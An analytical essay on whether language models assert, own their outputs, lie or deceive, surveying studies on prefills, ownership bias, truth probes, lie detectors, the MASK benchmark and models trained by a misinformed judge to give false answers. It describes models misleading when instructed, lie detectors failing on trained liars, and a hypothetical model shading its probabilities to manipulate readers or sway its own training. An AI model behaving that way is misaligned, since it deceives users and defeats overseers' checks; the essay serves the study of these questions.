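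The characters also judged each other's summaries. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether a character claimed a text was how much more uncertain the Assistant was about the text than the character was. G. tried every other character in the Assistant's place, and the Assistant was among the three best points of comparison for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. This suggests that a post-trained model has a default voice to which it compares the others, and that a base model lacks one. Having a default voice doesn't give the network a way to tell what it has written.

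### Words put in its mouth

Nothing in a base model distinguishes the sentences it helped to produce from those a user typed, so it is equally likely to defend either. Developers and users can also write the opening of a chatbot's reply, called a prefill. If post-training taught a model to take responsibility for its own sentences, we would expect it to treat a prefill differently from sentences it produced.

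G. and Lindsey first tested whether the model settles on a topic before it starts to write. They gave base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. For every request, the tuned model chose the same few topics much more consistently than the base model did. When they then made the tuned model start with a different topic, such as haggis, its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when they had asked it about haggis, whereas the base model's entropy was lower.

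The tuned model could also report whether its reply had started with a prefill. To find out how, the researchers altered the intermediate results that a network stores for earlier tokens and uses when processing later ones. After the model had written about haggis from a prefill, they replaced its stored results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". In all five subjects where they tried this, the model mostly stopped reporting a prefill. The opposite swap made it report prefills that had never happened.

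G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as an intention that the model compares with its reply. A simpler possible explanation is that the model checks whether the reply fits the question, without having stored any intention. A reply about haggis fits the question when the results for "Describe haggis" are in place, but with the original results it is only one of many possible replies.

An experiment by Lindsey is harder to explain this way. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had added the concept of bread to the network's activity while it read the sentence, the model was much more likely to answer that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Adding a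 different concept didn't have this effect, and neither did adding bread after the word had appeared. The model's answer seems to depend on both the text and its earlier internal state.

Opus 4.1 can sometimes disown a word because nothing in its earlier activity led to it, which is the closest any of the experiments comes to ownership. But it owns whatever fits that activity, even if someone else supplied it. If a user filled in "Canberra" as the reply to a question about Australia's capital, the model would have no basis for disowning it. A person who blurts out "Sydney" while thinking of Canberra, however, has still said "Sydney" and has to correct it. A base model has no known way to distinguish its own slip from someone else's insertion, but neither Lindsey's experiment nor the one with stored results tested whether it can.

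### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tests whether tuned models treat an answer differently when it seems to be theirs. The researchers showed each model a question from the exam with an answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how they were asked. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in that case, by 8 to 22 points.

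The researchers call this an "ownership bias". They tried all four options for every question, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were wrong, and the model would never have chosen many of them. Labeling an answer as the assistant's was still enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, compared with 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

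On commitment accounts, this result is mixed. A speaker who commits herself to a claim stands by it, and the models stand by what their turn contains. But she also commits herself to having grounds for the claim. Having said that the capital is Sydney gives her a reason to defend or withdraw the claim, but not to think it more likely to be true.

It is also unclear whether post-training creates the bias, because the researchers didn't run this test on base models. In tests by Han and colleagues, base models were already swayed most by the assistant's turn, although most of them lost this pattern after tuning. Part of the bias may therefore come from pretraining data, in which people in dialogues mostly stay consistent with what they have just said.

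### Answering for a statement later

None of these studies tests whether a model takes responsibility for what it has said after the conversation ends. Most cover a single exchange, and the longest delay is one turn. Chatbots do retract claims within a conversation, sometimes too readily. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was true, replied that it was false, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

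An experiment could come closer to showing whether a chatbot answers for its statements. Suppose a chatbot with a memory of past conversations has told a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. In a later conversation about something else, it comes across a page that names Canberra. A geographer would correct her own mistake without being asked, and would feel less obliged to correct the user's. Researchers could check whether the chatbot shows the same pattern, and whether it still does when they plant someone else's mistake in its memory as its own. If it passed, it would be answering for its statements, at least in its behaviour.

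That would still leave out the condition that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. When users complain, a developer may train the next version to make fewer mistakes, but the developer, not the model, loses customers. Low entropy, a planted concept and a confidence score don't show whether anything is at stake for the model. It is hard to think of a measurement that could show this without a theory of what it takes for a model to have interests.

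### A threshold or a matter of degree?

Most of the measured changes are gradual. The advantage on a model's own text grows with size and with each stage of training, and even strong models miss most planted concepts. The most abrupt change is in false alarms about planted concepts, which preference training reduces from a high rate to almost none. Different abilities also appear at different stages. In the Olmo family, the model's advantage on its own text in the assistant's turn appears with imitation training, but the ability to tell whether a concept has been planted appears only with preference training. Anyone naming the point at which a model starts asserting would therefore have to say which ability counts and why.

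More accurate answers and better recognition of its own text could bring a model closer to asserting under Williams and Bayne's idea of proto-assertion, which allows a model to acquire the features of an asserter one at a time. These improvements don't help much on Butlin and Viebahn's account, because a speaker with nothing at stake can't make assertions, however much it improves in these ways.

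The Olmo results also suggest that training on a lot of assistant text isn't enough to explain what post-training does. Olmo 3 Base had been trained extensively to predict a helpful assistant during mid-training, but it showed essentially no advantage on its own text, and the base checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 still raised many false alarms. G. and Lindsey suggest it may matter that post-training usually adjusts the model only on the assistant's side of the conversation, whereas pretraining treats every voice in a document alike. They don't claim to have a full explanation, and nobody has yet tested this one by post-training a model equally on both sides.

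## Can a base model be dishonest?

If a base model asserts nothing, it can't lie. It might still be dishonest, because people can be dishonest without asserting anything. For example, a man who winds back the mileage counter on his car before selling it has cheated the buyer, even if he never mentions the mileage.

### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying, in which a liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A generated encyclopedia entry that names Sydney as Australia's capital fails the first condition if base models assert nothing. Even if they do assert things, the entry has no addressee. An earlier version of the article adds that nobody can lie by leaving something out, because an omission isn't a statement.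 Silence can be a lie only if people have agreed beforehand on what it will mean.

Deceiving is broader than lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives its traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver believes to be false. Berger discusses an American court case in which an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had an account with a Swiss bank. Bronston replied that his company had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he had not.

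Berger also reports a definition meant for AI systems, which may not have intentions or beliefs. On this definition, a system deceives if its behaviour causes or prolongs false beliefs and it behaves that way because those beliefs serve its goals. The "Sydney" entry may well give a student a false belief. But that belief doesn't explain why the network gave "Sydney" the probability it did, so the entry isn't deceptive in this sense either.

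A base model could in principle deceive without asserting anything. On the traditional definitions, however, both liars and deceivers must have a belief that differs from the one they want to produce in others, and it isn't obvious that a base model has any beliefs.

### Does a base model have beliefs to depart from?

At each layer, a network's activity at a given token is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple true and false sentences, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and recorded the activity at the end of each one. In the larger models, the points for true sentences were clearly separated from those for false ones.

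A simple way to find the direction that separates them is to subtract the average point for false sentences from the average point for true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Researchers can then classify a new sentence by how far its point lies along $\theta$. A classifier that uses a network's activity in this way is called a probe. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on sentences about what Spanish words mean.

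The models were trained on prediction, but their activity carries information about truth that likelihood alone doesn't provide. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. In a set of negated sentences about Spanish words, likelihood and truth had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false sentences in sets like this.

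Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use this information. They showed a model two labelled examples and then a sentence followed by "This statement is:", which the model had to continue with TRUE or FALSE. If they added $\theta$ to the activity over a false sentence, the model should have become more likely to write TRUE. They measured the effect as

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

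where $D$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. A value of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false sentences TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. With a direction taken from sentences about cities and their negations, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85. The reverse shift, which made true sentences look false, had an effect of 0.97.

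However, a direction taken from likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth. A direction can therefore change a model's verdicts without representing truth. The effects may have occurred because likelihood and truth nearly coincided in the sentences used for this test.

### Why prediction might need truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why prediction training could produce a truth direction. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In their toy version, each training text states two facts, such as the capitals of two countries. With probability $\rho$, both answers are right. Otherwise, both are random. A network that has memorised the facts can check the first answer, work out which kind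 of text it is in, and predict the second answer better. With a long list of possible answers, this lowers its average error on the second answer by about

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The saving is 0.69 when half the texts are right and only 0.056 when 99% are, but even the smaller saving was enough for a small network to develop a truth direction. At 99%, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network started to give the right second answer a lower probability if the first answer was wrong.

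Their evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events labelled "certainly false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would contribute a "false" event.

Their test on Llama 3 8B is more persuasive. The right answer to a question was about four and a half times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's activity towards "true", the right answer tended to become more probable again, even after false sentences. In the example with two possible authors, a sentence about Toronto similarly made "Canberra" less probable.

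If Ravfogel and colleagues are right, a base model uses information about truth to infer what sort of author wrote the text it is continuing. A person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so if asked, unless she has a reason not to, whereas a base model with the same information will write whatever the author would.

### Doubts about reading beliefs from activity

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters to classify sentences as true or false. The probes were right on 81% to 83% of sentences about scientific facts, but on only 37% to 41% of sentences that negated such facts. Adding other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to no more than 60%. They also tried a probe that needs no labels and looks for a feature with opposite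 values in a sentence and its negation, but it usually learned only to detect the negation. Marks and Tegmark had more success with negated sentences, so part of the problem may lie in the choice of model and training sentences.

Even with better-chosen sentences, a probe could be tracking what is commonly believed, or what textbooks say, rather than truth. Researchers can only train probes on sentences they can label with confidence, and those are mostly sentences that nearly everyone agrees on. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments can't rule out these alternatives. The problem is especially serious for a base model, because it learns to predict what people commonly write. If a direction only marks common belief, it doesn't show that the network has a view of its own.

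Levinstein and Herrmann also describe someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain the information in the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he invests according to his own advice. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information that the network never uses. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark partly answer this worry.

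Despite their doubts, Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system that only predicts words can't have beliefs. They think the question is largely empirical, because tracking the truth may help with prediction. The evidence since then is mixed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that shifting a premise along a truth direction also shifts related conclusions, as we would expect of beliefs. But it also finds that irrelevant context can noticeably change a probe's truth score for a sentence.

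Base models probably have internal states that carry information about truth, or something close to it, and that influence the text. Whether or not these states count as beliefs, we can ask what it means when the text conflicts with them.

### When the middle layers have a better answer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied such departures in eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones. The models had to classify short texts, for example by sentiment, after seeing up to 40 labelled examples. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, with positive reviews labelled negative and negative ones positive.

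The researchers read out what a model would have predicted if it had stopped partway. To do this, they took its activity after an intermediate layer and applied the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activity into probabilities. In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples gave similar accuracy. Beyond a certain layer, accuracy improved with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones.

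| Base model | Wrong labels: whole network | Wrong labels: late layers disabled | Correct labels: whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% |

Disabling the late layers recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost to wrong labels in GPT-J and much less in the other two models, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the middle layers had the right answer. Removing five attention heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by an average of 38.9%, so a small part of the network did much of the copying. The instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

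Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. This is better described as correctly predicting a mistaken author than as lying. After 40 mislabelled reviews, the next label is very likely to be wrong too. To predict it, a network has to work out whether the review is positive or negative and then swap the label. The better answer in the middle layers may be a step in computing the wrong one.

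The examples also don't show why the labels look wrong. Whoever wrote the list may have misunderstood the task, be trying to mislead someone, or be using "negative" as a code word for "positive", in which case the labels aren't false. The network can make the same prediction in all three cases, but only the second involves dishonesty.

Base models write lies in the sense that novelists do. Suppose a character in a generated story tells an investor that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and later writes in his diary that it is really Canberra. He has lied, whereas in a version where he was mistaken, he would have written "Sydney" in the diary too. To continue either version well, a network has to keep track of what the character believes. This is a sophisticated ability, but it doesn't make the network a liar, just as it doesn't make a novelist one.

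Experiments on role play in tuned models show why a gap between text and internal state isn't enough for a lie. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. On a scale where probe readings average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, fine-tuning the model to play these characters raised the readings for falsehoods the characters would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended such falsehoods 14% of the time.

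The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more generally. This fine-tuning raised the model's internal readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time. If every mismatch between a model's text and its internal state counted as a lie, the model playing Darwin would be the worse liar, because its internal readings changed less.

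### Do lie detectors settle the matter?

A reliable lie detector would make these judgements easier, but Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Cooney tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models and on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Every detector that relied on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on the trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

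Detectors that look for falsehood also often miss other forms of deception. Berger gave three chatbots 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading answer 74 times. A standard truth probe flagged 84% of that model's false answers but only 47% of its misleading ones. Training the probe on dialogues raised its detection rate for misleading answers to 64%. The experiment shows that the models could mislead when instructed to, but it isn't evidence that they wanted to.

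### How the MASK benchmark measures lying

Researchers can also look for lies without examining a model's activity. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to believe the statement. The benchmark contains 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to say something false.

A made-up scenario in the same style might cast the model as the press officer of a company that sells tours of "Sydney, Australia's capital". A journalist asks whether Sydney really is the capital, and the model's reply is treated as its statement. To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure, and sometimes add indirect questions. Another language model extracts the answers. The benchmark records a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other but conflict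 with the press officer's reply, and no belief if the neutral answers are inconsistent. The researchers don't check for an intention to mislead, because they consider that intention part of the scenario.

This design separates honesty from accuracy. A model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital would be inaccurate but honest. Among ten prominent chatbots of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% of scenarios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more.

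The method assumes that the same speaker answers the neutral questions and the journalist. That is a reasonable starting point for a chatbot, because post-training gives it a default character. But for a base model, the neutral questions and the press interview are different documents. The speaker is probably a reference writer in the first and a press officer in the second.

Suppose a base model always writes "Canberra" after the neutral questions but defends "Sydney" in seven out of ten interviews. MASK would give it a lie rate of 70%, but the conflict shows only that the model continues different documents differently. We could get a similar figure by taking the neutral answers from an encyclopedia and the interviews from a company's archive, without showing that any individual had said something she didn't believe. Checking that the neutral answers are consistent doesn't rule this out,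 because they all imply the same kind of author.

The assumption may not always hold for chatbots either. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used the same comparison to collect lies from open models in 12 settings. The paper acknowledges that a model may hold different beliefs while playing a company's representative, in which case some of the statements recorded as lies weren't lies. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidates.

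They then trained models to detect these lies, and measured the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random truthful answer. Guessing would score 0.5. The detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. This may be because they had learned to recognise a change of context instead of dishonesty. A detector trained on conflicts between a base model's documents would be even more likely to do that.

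### Learning from a judge who is wrong about fruit

Developers could also turn a base model into something closer to a liar. In the project *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions about short passages. They used another model as a judge and deliberately made it mark true answers about fruit as false and false ones as true. They trained some models on the answers the judge approved and others by reinforcement learning, with the judge's confidence in an answer as the reward. Several of the trained models started as base models.

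To tell lies from mistakes, the researchers changed the passage and watched what happened to the answer.

| Answer if the passage says apples are high in potassium | Answer if it says they are low in potassium | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Honest |
| High | High | Unclear |
| Low | Low | Unclear |
| Low | High | Lying |

A model that is merely misinformed about apples would give the same answer both times, but a model that always contradicts the passage must be using it to determine which answer is false. A version of GPT-3.5 trained this way contradicted the passage both times when asked about apples and potassium.

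When all the training questions were about fruit, the models also gave false answers about other subjects. On a test in which half the questions were about fruit, the Llama 2 7B version answered truthfully only 14.8% of the time, and the GPT-3.5 version 13.3%. When asked "Are you sure?", larger models maintained their false answers more often than smaller ones.

Hofstätter and colleagues argue informally that these falsehoods are intentional, because training gave the models the goal of being judged truthful. But a model that always contradicts the passage need not have any goal about what the judge believes. A thermometer with its scale upside down also tracks the temperature but always gives the wrong reading. A simple rule such as "contradict the passage" would also explain the false answers about other subjects, without any general disposition to deceive.

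Two other results make a stable intention to deceive less likely. First, adding two correct answers to the prompt, one about a bank and one about a hooded figure, raised the Llama model's truthfulness from 14.8% to 47.7% and GPT-3.5's from 13.3% to 26.6%. Reading those answers would give a person set on deceiving a judge no reason to stop, but a system that infers what sort of author it is continuing would have one. Second, the GPT-3.5 version answered that bananas are green whatever the passage said. It suggested an apple when asked what to paint with a girl who loves yellow, but a banana when an artist needed something yellow for a still life. It seems to have no single belief about bananas that its answers could contradict.

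Even so, the models trained by reinforcement learning came closer to deception than a base model does. The judge had false beliefs about fruit and rewarded answers that matched them, so the models gave false answers. Under the definition meant for AI systems, this looks like deception if we count earning the reward as the model's goal. Pretraining doesn't reward the network for misleading a document's author.

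### A predictor that shades its forecasts

In all these cases, the false sentences belong to an author or come from later training. The network could be dishonest more directly by deliberately distorting its probabilities. Suppose its internal state supports a probability of 0.9 for "Canberra", but it outputs 0.5 because it aims to make more readers believe Sydney is Australia's capital, or to influence how training changes its weights. Like winding back a car's mileage counter, this would be an attempt to deceive even if the probabilities aren't assertions.

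Pretraining discourages a model from shading its forecasts, which means giving a probability other than its best estimate. The training text already exists, so a forecast can't change which word comes next, and under the logarithmic penalty, shading raises the average error. If "Canberra" comes next 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.5 adds about 0.37 to that error, so training tends to push the forecast back towards 0.9. A low training error doesn't rule out shading, though, because it could survive more easily in contexts that hardly ever occur in training, or if the network could detect that it was no longer being trained.

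A forecast can also influence the text that later models train on. Suppose a fraction $m$ of future articles come from the model, which names Canberra with probability $p$, and people write the rest, naming Canberra with frequency $h$. The overall frequency will be

$$(1-m)h+mp$$

Unless the model writes everything, the forecast matches this only if $p=h$. As long as people write what they would have written anyway, the model can't make a wrong forecast come true.

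The result changes if people copy what they read. Suppose they all repeat whichever city most articles name. Then a model that always writes "Canberra" will correctly predict what future articles say, but so will one that always writes "Sydney". A model that chose "Sydney" because of its effect on readers would be manipulating them, even though it predicted the text perfectly. Ordinary pretraining does not reward a network for making such a choice, because it scores the network on documents that already exist.

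Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated on short factual answers. This is evidence against widespread shading, but only weak evidence about shading confined to rare prompts. Researchers could look for rare shading by comparing forecasts in matched documents that differ in whether a shaded forecast could affect the model's readers or its later training. A difference would still need careful interpretation, since people may also write differently in the two kinds of document. None of the experiments on truth directions, false examples or calibration gives a reason to think that a base model shades its forecasts in this way.

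### What to say instead of "honest"

Calling a base model honest would be as misleading as calling it a liar, because both words imply that it has a view that it either shares or hides. More exact terms exist for what people usually want to know.

A base model is accurate if its answers are true, but any accuracy figure or claim that it is well calibrated has to include the prompts used. A base model is faithful to its context if it gives each continuation about the probability that a writer of such documents would write it. Researchers can test this by measuring the model's error on documents it hasn't seen.

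Fidelity to the context and accuracy can conflict, as they do in the comic story and the school quizzes, where "Sydney" is the more faithful answer. Someone who wants facts from a base model therefore has to choose a context in which the faithful continuation is also accurate, such as a list of questions with correct answers.

Someone can use a base model to mislead people by choosing a misleading prompt. If the owner of a tour company prompts a base model with brochures that name Sydney as Australia's capital, and publishes the output as a guidebook, her readers can rightly call her dishonest, but the model has only continued the text in keeping with its prompt.
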